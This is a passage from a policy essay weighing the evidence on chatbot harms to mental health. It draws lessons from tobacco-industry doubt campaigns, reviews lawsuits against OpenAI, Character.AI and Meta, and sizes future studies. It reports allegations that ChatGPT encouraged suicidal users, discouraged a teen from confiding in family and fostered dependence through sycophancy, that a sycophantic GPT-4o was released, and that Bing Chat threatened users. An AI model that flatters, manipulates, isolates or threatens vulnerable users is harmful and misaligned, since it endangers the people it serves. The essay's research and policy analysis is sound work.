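The main objection to a lower threshold is that it produces more false alarms. Suppose researchers suspect 100 harms, of which 10 are real. Under a strict standard, they might accept 6 of the real harms and 2 of the 90 false ones. Under a looser one, they might accept 9 of the real harms and 18 of the false ones. They would miss one real harm instead of four, but two-thirds of the harms they accepted would be false. In the 1940s, a low threshold could have led Britain to act against road tar, which had a credible mechanism for causing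 lung cancer, while cigarettes still looked harmless to most doctors.

Hill's example of a mistake that would do little harm turned out to be harmful. In 1983 the makers of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, stopped selling it while facing lawsuits claiming that it caused birth defects. Later research did not support the claim. After sales stopped, birth defects did not become less common, but more pregnant women went to hospital with severe vomiting. American regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

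Restrictions on chatbots could also take away something useful. Some people talk to a chatbot at three in the morning because nobody else is available, and a sudden ban could leave them with no one to talk to. Safeguards can also leave people without a response, as a filter apparently did when chatbots gave blank replies in Rein and colleagues' tests.

Lowering the threshold for secretive companies gives them a reason to cooperate, but a company's secrecy is weak evidence that its product is dangerous. Users of a harmless product could lose a feature they value because the company was secretive. A fine or a legal duty to share data would fall on the company instead.

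These objections apply much more to bans than to trials of remedies. Orben and Matias propose requiring less evidence to start testing a remedy, not to impose it on everyone. A low threshold is reasonable for a randomised trial of break reminders, which would affect a limited number of people and could stop if participants got worse. The same threshold would be much harder to justify for withdrawing a companion chatbot from millions of users at once, because those who depended on it most might be harmed before anyone knew the effects.

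## How the tobacco industry contested the evidence, and who holds the chatbot data

The Surgeon General's committee reached its conclusion in 1964, after ten years of organised opposition from cigarette makers. On 15 December 1953, soon after news that cigarette tar had caused tumours in mice, six American tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton in New York. The firm's president, John Hill, thought simply denying the danger would convince nobody, so he advised the companies to present the link between smoking and cancer as an unresolved scientific controversy.

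### The tobacco campaign

On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, reaching about 43 million people. They said that lung cancer had many possible causes, that experts disagreed about them, and that nobody had proved cigarettes were one. They added that the statistics against smoking could apply equally to many other features of modern life, and promised to make people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business".

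Some of this was defensible at the time. Lung cancer does have several causes, the cohort studies had not yet produced results, and many doctors still had doubts. But the claim about modern life was wrong, because nobody had found any other feature of it that differed so much between patients and controls. Results from the British and American cohorts appeared later that year, but the companies kept making much the same claims for decades.

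The companies also set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, under Clarence Cook Little, a well-known geneticist. It funded research in genetics, immunology, virology and cell biology. Much of this was competent science, but little of it tested whether smoking caused disease, so it was unlikely to produce evidence against cigarettes. The companies could still cite the grants as a sign of good faith. Their lawyers chose some of the projects, partly to find expert witnesses for court.

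Industry spokesmen pointed to heredity, viruses and air pollution as possible causes of lung cancer. Air pollution does cause some lung cancer, but that does not make smoking harmless. The spokesmen seldom mentioned that pollution could not explain why smokers had so much more lung cancer than non-smokers in the same town.

They also kept asking for stronger proof. After researchers compared patients with controls, critics wanted studies that followed people over time. Once those cohort studies agreed with the earlier results, critics asked for tumours in animals that had breathed smoke, or a complete account of how smoke turns a cell cancerous. Cornfield's team replied in 1959, in a passage that Parascandola and colleagues quote, that a rule against assessing the evidence until the last piece is in "would be a novel one for science".

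The American Tobacco Company's studies of its own workers, which the 1964 committee rejected for "major defects", show how a company can get a reassuring result without falsifying anything. Suppose that smokers die at 1.6 times the rate of non-smokers, and that 80% of the workers smoke, compared with 60% of the public. Suppose also that people healthy enough to work die at three-quarters the rate of the general public with the same smoking habits. The workers' death rate, relative to the public's, would then be

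0.75 × (1 + 0.8 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.82

Workers in a factory where smoking was killing many of them would seem 18% safer than average. The committee did not ask who had paid for the studies.

Nobody can say how many people kept smoking because of the campaign. American cigarette sales rose from 369 billion in 1954 to 488 billion in 1961, even as the evidence against smoking became strong, and sales per person rose by 20%. Advertising, rising incomes and confidence in filters probably all contributed to the increase.

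### What the companies knew

Many of the companies' internal papers became public in the 1990s, through leaks and lawsuits. They include these:

| Year | Document |
|---|---|
| 1953 | Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviews published studies and concludes that they tend to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer |
| 1958 | Three British industry scientists visit American laboratories and report that nearly everyone they met believes smoking causes lung cancer |
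| 1963 | Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, writes that nicotine is addictive |
| 1969 | A Brown & Williamson memo on strategy contains the sentence "Doubt is our product" |
| 1972 | A vice-president of the Tobacco Institute describes the industry's approach as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" |

On cancer, Teague was reading the same journals as everyone else, and the British visitors were reporting other scientists' opinions, so these papers do not reveal a secret proof. The companies' offence was to publicly deny what their own staff privately accepted. On addiction they were well ahead of outsiders, since Yeaman called nicotine addictive 25 years before the Surgeon General did. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies still told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

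The US government sued the main tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress had written mainly to fight organised crime. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public about disease, addiction, second-hand smoke, marketing to the young and the supposed safety of "light" cigarettes. She wrote that they had sold their product "with zeal, with deception, with a single-minded focus on their financial success".

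An appeals court had already ruled that she could not make the companies hand over their past profits, but she ordered them to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar" and to publish corrections. The appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009. Disputes over the wording then delayed the corrections until November 2017, almost 64 years after the Frank Statement.

The government's case was about fraud, so it had to show that what the companies told people differed from what they believed. It did not have to prove that smoking had killed any particular person. Only the companies' own files could show that difference, and getting them took decades.

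### Criticism and manufactured doubt

Berkson and Fisher made some of the same objections as the industry, and Fisher took its money. But Berkson gave a numerical example that anyone could check, and Fisher named a finding about inhaling that would count against him. Their objections improved the science because other researchers had to work out how large a bias, or how strong the effect of a hidden gene, would have to be to explain the link between smoking and disease. The industry's own memos describe doubt as the aim of its campaign, and it was not waiting for a particular result to settle the question.

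Readers can't always tell from a critic's argument whether a company sponsored it, since companies can sponsor good objections. Payment is a reason to check an argument carefully and ask what the sponsor left out, but it doesn't make a sound argument unsound. Chris Ferguson's claim that depressed people may overestimate their use of technology is right or wrong regardless of who likes the conclusion. Lawyers who represent bereaved families also have an interest in how people read the evidence, and their cases still deserve an answer.

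### How chatbot companies compare

Chatbot companies have been more open than cigarette makers were in the 1950s. OpenAI staff helped to write Fang and colleagues' paper on a trial in which people who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier. The company published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, whereas no cigarette maker volunteered an estimate of how many of its customers showed signs of disease. OpenAI also admitted that it had released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

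But OpenAI also decides which questions anyone can answer with its logs. It could compare how often hundreds of millions of people show signs of crisis before and after each change to a model. The figures it published in October 2025 did not include that comparison.

Selective publication can mislead even if every published study is honest. Suppose heavy use multiplies the risk of some harm by 1.3, and a company runs ten studies, each large enough to give a confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.9. By chance, some estimates will be higher than 1.3 and some lower. If the company publishes only the three lowest, they will average about 1.05, and readers will conclude there is little to worry about. If studies had to be listed in a public register before their results were known, readers could see that seven were missing.

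*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Bing Chat, which Microsoft introduced in February 2023, sometimes threatened users. Microsoft corrected the behaviour but never published an account of what had gone wrong. The company may have been embarrassed rather than trying to deceive anyone, but other developers lost the chance to learn from the failure. The paper also points out that technology companies employ or fund many of the academics who study AI, as tobacco companies once funded health researchers.

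The analogy with tobacco is weakest on what the companies know. By 1958, scientists inside the tobacco industry largely accepted that smoking caused cancer. It is not clear that anyone at OpenAI knows whether ChatGPT causes psychosis, because counting distressed users is not enough to establish that. A company that has never made the right comparison can truthfully say it has no evidence of harm.

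### Lawsuits over deaths and delusions

In the first prominent case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot. Character.AI argued that the Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this argument at such an early stage and let most of the case go ahead. The two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury weighed the evidence.

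In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied that he had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and do harm in the next, and someone already suicidal may be easier to harm.

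Many similar cases followed. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that 33 coordinated lawsuits were before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco on 1 December 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and died in April 2026. His family alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticized death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he said he was thinking of suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes another case, in which a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death.

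Other plaintiffs are alive and say that ChatGPT made them delusional. Two legal groups filed seven lawsuits in California in November 2025, three of them for plaintiffs like these. One of the groups, Tech Justice Law (2026), announced the Habib family's suit in October, along with others over mental health harms. Plaintiffs who have recovered can testify about what they believed and when, which makes it easier to establish the order of events.

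Much of the San Francisco litigation depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, whereas people who sue over a service usually have to prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families reply that the company designed it to be emotionally intimate, and that this design is the defect. Either way, the families will have to prove that ChatGPT caused the harm.

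The number of lawsuits doesn't show how often chatbots contribute to suicide. About 9 people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 108,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect. Lawyers also choose the cases with the most damaging logs. A jury could correctly decide that a chatbot contributed to one boy's death even if chatbots in general prevented more deaths than they caused, or the reverse.

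State governments are making a different kind of case. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, filed on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. They allege that the products encouraged suicide and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, and that the company used sycophancy to make people dependent and collected children's data without proper consent.

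As in the tobacco racketeering case, the states are challenging what a company told the public. They could win by showing that OpenAI's assurances went beyond its evidence, without establishing how many users it harmed. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states share the same lawyers and long passages of their complaints are identical, so the eight suits don't represent eight separate investigations.

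### The social media cases

Lawsuits against social media companies are a few years ahead of those against chatbot companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by YouTube and by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who had used their products since childhood. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the judge refused a new trial in June and that both companies appealed in July.

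In California, a "substantial factor" is one that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. It can be one cause among many. The jury therefore did not have to find that social media accounted for most of her illness, or estimate how much illness it causes among teenagers.

During the trial, the companies asked whether the claims conflicted with Section 230, an American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The woman's lawyers avoided that conflict by blaming design features such as autoplay. Section 230 would probably protect chatbot companies less, because their own software writes the replies.

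In August 2026, days after a trial began in Oakland, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from American states and territories. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Of this, $12 billion is guaranteed, and most of the rest depends on rivals such as TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18, which include a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Individuals and schools can still sue. Meta had settled the first school district's case earlier in the year, but about 1,200 districts remained (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit*).

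According to EPIC, an American privacy group, the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, which they had obtained through the courts. Two examples of that research had already become public. In 2021 a former employee leaked a slide reporting that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Court papers released in November 2025 described a 2020 study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the project. One employee worried that keeping the result quiet would make Meta look like the tobacco companies.

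Neither finding is strong evidence of harm. The girls on the slide were giving their own opinion of what caused their feelings, and the 32% figure covers only times when they felt bad. People who gave up Facebook knew they had done so, and may have expected to feel better. Meta said it ended the study because the method was flawed, which could be true. But it could have published the study, explained its flaws, and let other researchers run a better one. The documents are better evidence of what Meta's staff suspected than of Facebook's effects on people.

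These cases may also discourage companies from looking for harm. If an internal study can cost a company billions of dollars in court, a cautious lawyer will advise against it. Casper and colleagues quote published legal guidance that warns engineers about putting safety concerns in emails. They propose making internal studies of harm compulsory, so that a company that investigates its product is no worse off than one that does not.

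### Whether to wait for more evidence

S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, helped delay action on smoking and later turned against the company. Casper and colleagues quote his view that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". They argue that industries have often used such demands to oppose regulation, first over tobacco and later over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Evidence also depends on what companies disclose and what is easy to measure, so a government that acts only on existing evidence will neglect harms that nobody has studied.

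Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what a company may do with its system, for example by banning companion chatbots for children. Process rules govern how the company works, for example by requiring it to assess risks, report serious incidents and let outsiders test its products. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including reports on how people use a system after its release and protection for whistleblowers.

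One of their targets is a 2024 essay by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who want policy to follow scientific evidence and governments to have strong evidence before taking drastic measures. Casper and colleagues call its proposals vague and complain that it did not disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but those ties, like Fisher's fees, do not settle whether the argument is right.

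Bommasani's group has since made its position more specific. It acknowledges that tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to prevent regulation, and says that policy should speed up the production of evidence. It wants governments to encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure, monitor harm after release, and protect independent researchers from legal threats and account bans. It also asks researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to that of existing technology. A chatbot's marginal risk to a lonely person depends on whether they would otherwise turn to a friend, an internet forum, or nobody.

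The two groups therefore agree about most of what should happen now. They differ in emphasis, and probably in how much proof they would want before restricting a product. Green's "always" is too strong, since the campaign against Bendectin shows that acting on bad evidence also hurts people. But by the earlier formula, a duty to report data needs much less evidence than a ban, because reporting does little damage if the product is harmless.

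Process rules for chatbots have a drawback that Casper's team says little about. To report how many users are suicidal, a company has to search private conversations for signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI already does this, but a smaller company might not, and a law could require it to start.

### Routes to the data

Doll and Hill could ask people how much they smoked, but few people can say how many hours they spent on a chatbot in a given month, which version they used or how often it agreed with them. The companies' logs contain all of this, and researchers might get access to them in several ways.

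| Route | What researchers could get | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Donation by users | Full conversations with dates | Volunteers are unusual |
| EU Digital Services Act | Data from large platforms, by legal right | It may not cover private chats |
| Federal Trade Commission orders | Companies' own tests and records of complaints | The commission decides what to publish |
| State reporting laws | Yearly counts | No comparison group |
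| Court discovery | Internal studies and messages | Slow, and often secret |
| Independent auditors | Raw data and access to staff | Reports may stay confidential |

**Donation by users** already works on a small scale. ChatGPT lets people download their history, and European law gives residents a right to a copy of their personal data. The 19 logs in the study of delusional spirals came from users, as will those in the UCSF project. Researchers do not need the company's permission, so it cannot block a study it dislikes. But volunteers may not be typical users, and a download leaves out deleted conversations and those with other companies' chatbots.

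**The Digital Services Act** is a European Union law that lets approved researchers demand data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern a systemic risk, which under the law includes serious harm to mental well-being. The detailed rules for data access took effect in October 2025. This is the most promising model because researchers choose the question and a national regulator, not the company, decides whether to approve each request.

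It is unclear whether the law covers chatbots. It defines a platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, which a private conversation with ChatGPT does not do. But ChatGPT can also search the web, and OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of that feature in 2025, far above the threshold. Treating ChatGPT as a search engine might therefore give access to its search data, though OpenAI could still argue that long personal conversations are not searches. Character.AI looks more like a platform because users can publish characters for others, but it would also need enough European users to be covered. Legislators could remove the doubt by naming chatbots in the law.

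The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can order companies to answer questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Much of what companies send in response stays confidential. The commission asked social media and video companies similar questions in December 2020 but did not publish its report until September 2024, and companies could release several generations of chatbots in that much time.

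**State reporting laws** require little so far. From July 2027, a California law requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The state will publish data from these reports, which will not contain personal information. Like OpenAI's weekly figures, the counts could change for reasons unrelated to users' health. They would be more useful if operators also had to report the number of users, their ages and their hours of use.

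**Court discovery**, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, produced the tobacco and Meta files. It can uncover abandoned studies and other material a company would never volunteer. In a copyright case brought by newspapers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. But the newspapers' experts could examine them only for that case, and most secrecy orders would prevent an epidemiologist from using the same material. If a case settles early, the documents may never become public.

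**Independent auditors** can see a company's data without waiting for a lawsuit. Meta's settlement provides for an auditor who has access to raw data, internal documents and staff, and who can take concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. The auditor's recommendations bind Meta only if the auditor finds a serious weakness, which Meta must then draw up a plan to correct. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the public will get summaries of the findings. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit group, told Bansal and Hendrix that the full reports would apparently stay confidential.

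An auditor inside a chatbot company could check whether its published figures were right and whether it had left any out, which would address the problem of the seven missing studies. But auditors usually check whether a company is keeping its promises, which is a different job from finding out whether its product causes depression. An audit's value also depends on who pays the auditor, who can dismiss them, and whether the company can delay or cut the auditor's reports.

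Under the settlement, Meta will help set up an independent research foundation and share data with it from users who consent, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. This is closer to what researchers need, but the Tobacco Industry Research Committee is a warning, since an industry also paid it to study health. Such a foundation would be more trustworthy if its scientists chose the questions, received the data before anyone at the company had analysed it, and could publish without approval.

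### Privacy and health records

Chat logs record only what people typed, so researchers would also need to know who became ill. They could find this out fairly easily in Denmark and other Nordic countries, where every resident has a personal number that links hospital, prescription and death records. Chatbot companies do not hold those numbers. Most accounts have only an email address or a telephone number, so somebody would have to match these to the personal numbers.

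A separate organisation could match chatbot users to their health records without the chatbot company learning who had been in hospital or researchers seeing any names. The company would send the organisation contact details and a random code for each user, and the health service would send contact details and a different random code for each patient. The organisation would work out which codes belonged to the same person, pass on only the paired codes, and delete the names. The company would then send hours of use under its codes, the health service would send diagnoses under its own, and researchers would combine them on a secure computer from which they could take only totals.

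Errors in matching accounts to people could hide part of an effect, and shared accounts could hide more of it than secret ones. Suppose that 5% of people are heavy users and that heavy use doubles the risk of psychosis. If half the heavy users look like light users because they have a second account that nobody can match, the measured relative risk will still be 1.95, because they make up so little of the comparison group. Now suppose instead that 5% of everyone else looks like a heavy user, perhaps because a teenager in the household uses a parent's account. Nearly half of the apparent heavy users will then be misclassified, and the measured relative risk will fall to 1.51.

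Hours of use are much less sensitive than conversations. People tell chatbots about affairs, crimes and illnesses, and often about friends who never agreed to be part of a study. Removing names does not make such text anonymous, because anyone who knows a man could recognize him from what he says about his job, his village and his divorce. To measure how often a chatbot agreed with delusions, researchers could have a classifying program run on the company's computers and receive only the scores. They would need an independent check that the program had run on all the data.

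Asking for consent protects people but can distort the results, as when patients share their logs because they blame the chatbot. Nordic researchers often use health registers without asking each person, under strict legal controls. Many people might accept the same approach for records of how many hours they use a chatbot if they could opt out, but using the text of their conversations would be far more intrusive.

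Researchers must also protect the data from courts and the police. An American study of suicidal users could collect confessions that a prosecutor or divorce lawyer would want. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issues certificates that let scientists refuse most demands for such data. These certificates cover only the researchers' copy, so a court can still order the chatbot company to hand over the originals.

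## Which studies would settle the question, and how long they would take

No single study could test all the possible harms of chatbots, because they differ too much in how common they are and how quickly they appear. Researchers could probably find out within three years whether chatbots make existing delusions worse. Finding out whether growing up with chatbots affects people's social skills would take more than a decade. The durations in this table are rough estimates that include about a year for funding, ethical approval and access to data.

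| Outcome | Best design | Data needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening of existing delusions | Randomised trial of help with cutting down | Relapses, judged by doctors who do not know who got help | 3 years |
| First onset of delusions | Case-control study, then linked records | Hours of use before the first symptoms, and diagnoses | 2–3 years, then 3–5 more |
| Suicidal acts | Case-control study in emergency departments, then linked records | Hours of use before the attempt, and hospital and death records | 2–3 years, then 3–5 more |
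| Loneliness and dependence | Randomised trial of reduced use or a redesigned chatbot | Loneliness scores, time with other people, failed attempts to stop | 2–3 years |
| Depression | The same trial, with longer follow-up | PHQ-9 scores and diagnoses over two years | 3–4 years |
| Loss of social contact and social skill | Cohort recruited at 10 or 11 | Records of use, and reports from classmates and teachers | First results in 3–4 years, full results in about 15 |

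### How many people a study needs

The size of a study depends mostly on how rare the outcome is and how small an effect the researchers want to detect. They usually aim for 80% power, which means that if the effect is as large as they suppose, four studies in five would detect it. They also usually choose a two-sided 5% test, so that if there were no effect, one study in 20 would still find a difference in one direction or the other.

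For two groups of equal size, the number of events needed, such as first psychotic episodes, is about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln RR)²

where ln is the natural logarithm and RR is the relative risk. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a relative risk of 2, the formula gives about 65 events.

At the rate assumed earlier, 25 people in every 100,000 have a first psychotic episode each year. If heavy chatbot use doubled the risk, the two groups together would average 37.5 per 100,000, and observing 65 first episodes would take about 174,000 person-years. Researchers could follow 174,000 people for one year, or 17,400 for ten.

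| Relative risk | Events needed | Person-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4,300 |
| 3 | 26 | 52,000 |
| 2 | 65 | 174,000 |
| 1.5 | 191 | 611,000 |
| 1.3 | 456 | 1.6 million |

The formula is unreliable for as few as six events, but the first row shows why the smoking cohorts produced results so quickly. Smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about 10. If chatbots multiply the risk of psychosis by 1.3, researchers will need hundreds of times as many person-years to detect the increase.

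These figures also assume that half the people in the study are heavy users. If researchers recruited people regardless of how much they used chatbots, and 5% were heavy users, detecting a doubled risk would take about 344 events and 1.3 million person-years. Deliberately recruiting extra heavy users would be much cheaper. COSMOS, a study of mobile phones and health in six European countries, did something similar in Sweden and Finland. It recruited phone companies' customers and deliberately included more older heavy users and younger light users than a random sample would contain.

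COSMOS also shows how hard it is to recruit people. According to *Long-term effect of mobile phone use on sleep quality*, the researchers invited over 250,000 people in Sweden and 160,000 in Finland. About 20% of the Swedes and 8% of the Finns filled in the questionnaire and let the researchers see their phone company's records. If chatbot users were equally reluctant, enrolling 174,000 of them would take between 870,000 and 2.1 million invitations. More people might refuse if the researchers also wanted to read their conversations.

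### Psychosis and suicide

A trial in people who have already had psychosis could give the quickest answer, because relapses are common. Researchers could recruit patients who use chatbots heavily and randomly choose half to get help cutting down. If 40% of patients would relapse within a year if they carried on as usual, and 30% if they cut down, the trial would need about 356 patients in each group, assuming everyone who got help did cut down.

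Many patients asked to cut down on chatbot use would not do so, as the Lung Health Study found with smokers. If only half did, the difference between the groups would shrink from 10 percentage points to 5, and the trial would need about 1,470 patients in each group. That would require dozens of hospitals, but it is an ordinary size for a medical trial. Because the patients would already have had psychosis, the trial would not show whether chatbots cause it in people who have never had it.

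For first episodes, a case-control study is the best place to start. If 10% of controls were heavy users, researchers could detect an odds ratio of 2 with about 283 cases and 283 controls. A region of 2 million people would have about 500 first episodes a year, so if half of those patients took part, recruitment would take about 14 months. If only 5% of controls were heavy users, detecting the same odds ratio would take about 516 cases. Detecting an odds ratio of 1.3 would take about 2,290 cases, even with 10% of controls being heavy users. Several countries would have to work together on a study that large, and a small bias in who agreed to take part could then affect the result more than chance.

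Researchers could use linked records to check the result without asking patients to volunteer. In a country of 6 million people where 5% were heavy users, one year of records would be more than enough to detect a doubled risk. Detecting a relative risk of 1.3 would take about 19 months. Both estimates assume that every major chatbot company has supplied hours of use and that someone has matched them to health records. If researchers could match only a quarter of the population, detecting the smaller risk would take more than six years.

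Health records alone are much less useful when staff do not routinely ask patients about chatbots, as was the case for the records that Aarhus University searched. Psychiatric services could change this immediately by asking every new patient the same few questions about chatbot use. The answers would be easy to collect and available to researchers for later studies.

Deaths by suicide are rarer than first psychotic episodes. At a rate of 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, a study would need about 484,000 person-years to detect a doubled risk, even with groups of equal size. Suicide attempts are much more common. If hospitals treated 100 attempts per 100,000 people a year, a study would need only about 43,500 person-years. But attempts and deaths have partly different causes, so a study of attempts would not fully answer the question about deaths.

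### Depression and loneliness

Depression and loneliness are common enough for randomised trials, but the trials would have to last longer than the three or four weeks tried so far. Researchers could help randomly chosen heavy users cut down, or give people different versions of a chatbot, for example with and without memory of earlier conversations.

A trial in which people cut down on chatbots would mostly attract those who already want to use them less. These may be the people chatbots have harmed, so the trial could overstate the harm to contented users. A trial comparing different versions of a chatbot could include contented users, but it would measure the effect of a feature rather than the effect of using a chatbot. Researchers would learn more by running both trials than by running either alone.

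Suppose researchers want to detect an average difference of half a point on the PHQ-9, and scores have a standard deviation of 6 points. If everyone cooperated, they would need about 2,260 people in each group. If only half of those offered help to cut down did so, the average difference would fall to a quarter of a point and the number would quadruple to about 9,000. If a quarter of the participants then dropped out, the researchers would have to start with about 12,000 in each group. A university would struggle to recruit that many people in a year, though a chatbot company could do it in a day.

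The trial should measure people after one month, six months, a year and two years, because the first measurement might mainly capture the distress of losing a companion.

### Growing up with chatbots

No trial could reasonably keep children away from chatbots until they were adults, so evidence about the effects on social development will have to come mainly from cohort studies. Researchers should recruit children at 10 or 11, before most of them use chatbots heavily. If recruitment began in 2027, the first results on friendships and time spent with other people could appear by about 2031, but a child recruited at 11 would not turn 25 until 2041.

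Classmates and teachers could report who has friends, who resolves quarrels and who eats lunch alone, while devices could record chatbot use. This would avoid the weakness of studies in which the same person reports both. Maheux (2026) describes data from an app that parents use to monitor their children's phones and tablets. The data covered 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17, of whom 31.9% used a generative AI app between September 2024 and April 2025. The monitoring app could not record use on a school computer or a friend's phone, and families who pay to monitor their children may be unusual.

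Researchers would need more than one cohort, because children who turn 11 in 2033 will grow up with different chatbots from those earlier children used. They could recruit a new group of 11-year-olds every three years and compare each group with the previous one at the same age. Percy Stocks compared generations in a similar way to separate a real rise in lung cancer from better diagnosis. If social skills fell only in the later groups, and mainly among heavy users, chatbots would be a more likely cause than if every group had changed together.

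Researchers at Kent and Medway Medical School and other institutions have called for studies that follow people's relationships and social networks as well as individuals. They worry that people who get used to chatbots' instant replies and constant agreement may find human disagreement harder to accept, according to Kent and Medway Mental Health NHS Trust's *AI as companion and adviser* (2026). Randomly assigning whole schools, for example to lessons on limiting chatbot use, could test whether the effects spread between friends.

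A trial that randomises whole schools needs more pupils than one that randomises individuals, because pupils at the same school resemble one another. If each school contributes *m* pupils and the correlation between pupils at the same school is *r*, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 3,140 pupils if researchers randomise individuals. With 100 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.02, it takes nearly three times as many, or about 9,400 pupils in 94 schools.

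### Ruling out harm

No study can rule out every harm, however small, because a confidence interval always has some width. Researchers instead have to choose the smallest harm that would matter and show that the whole interval lies below it. They should publish that threshold before they see the data, since otherwise a company might set it too high, or a campaigner might set it so low that no study could meet it.

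Suppose researchers want to exclude a relative risk of 1.2 for psychosis. Among 12 million heavy users, an increase of that size would mean about 600 additional first episodes a year. If chatbots have no effect, the formula for detecting a relative risk also gives the number of events needed to exclude it, which for 1.2 is about 945. At 25 events per 100,000 person-years, researchers would need about 3.8 million person-years of data. Excluding a relative risk of 1.5 would take about 764,000 person-years, and excluding a doubled risk about 261,000.

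Research on mobile phones and brain tumours gives some idea of what a reassuring result looks like. *The Controversy about a Possible Relationship between Mobile Phone Use and Cancer* lists the results of a Danish study of 420,095 phone subscribers. After an average of about eight years, the subscribers had brain tumours as often as the rest of the population (relative risk 1.0, confidence interval 0.9 to 1.1). If the study was sound, it excluded an average increase in risk of more than about 10%.

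But those who had subscribed for at least ten years had only 0.66 times the usual risk (0.44 to 0.95). Phones are unlikely to prevent brain tumours, so either this was chance or early subscribers differed from other people. The comparison group also included people whose employers paid for their phones, some of whom were probably heavy users. Problems like these can bias a result even when its confidence interval is narrow.

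Careless measurement is especially dangerous in a study meant to show safety. Suppose that heavy chatbot use multiplies the risk of psychosis by 1.4, but half of the people recorded as heavy users are really light users. The measured relative risk will be about 1.2. Such errors make harm harder to detect, so they help researchers who are trying to rule it out. Researchers can check whether the study detects a known association, such as the one between heavy cannabis use and psychosis. If it doesn't, its diagnoses or follow-up are probably poor. This check would not reveal errors in the recorded hours of chatbot use, which researchers would have to compare with the companies' logs.

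An accurate average can also conceal opposite effects. If chatbots doubled the risk in one-fifth of users and reduced it by a quarter in the rest, and everyone started with the same risk, the average relative risk would be

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.0

If chatbots doubled the risk for one user in five but lowered it enough among other users to offset the harm, even a perfect study of 3.8 million person-years would find no average effect. If chatbots helped nobody, a study that ruled out an average relative risk of 1.2 or higher could still miss a tripled risk in just under 10% of users.

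Researchers should therefore name in advance the groups they are most worried about, such as people with a family history of psychosis, under-18s and people who live alone. Each group needs enough events to be analysed separately. Searching dozens of groups afterwards would almost certainly turn up one that seemed to suffer harm, even if chatbots harmed nobody.

### Models that change during a study

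Companies replace chatbots faster than researchers can study them. At least two new versions of ChatGPT had appeared by the time Psychiatric News Alert reported Shen and colleagues' test of how ChatGPT responds to psychotic messages. A two-year trial might outlast half a dozen models, and a company could reply to any bad result by saying that it no longer sells the model tested.

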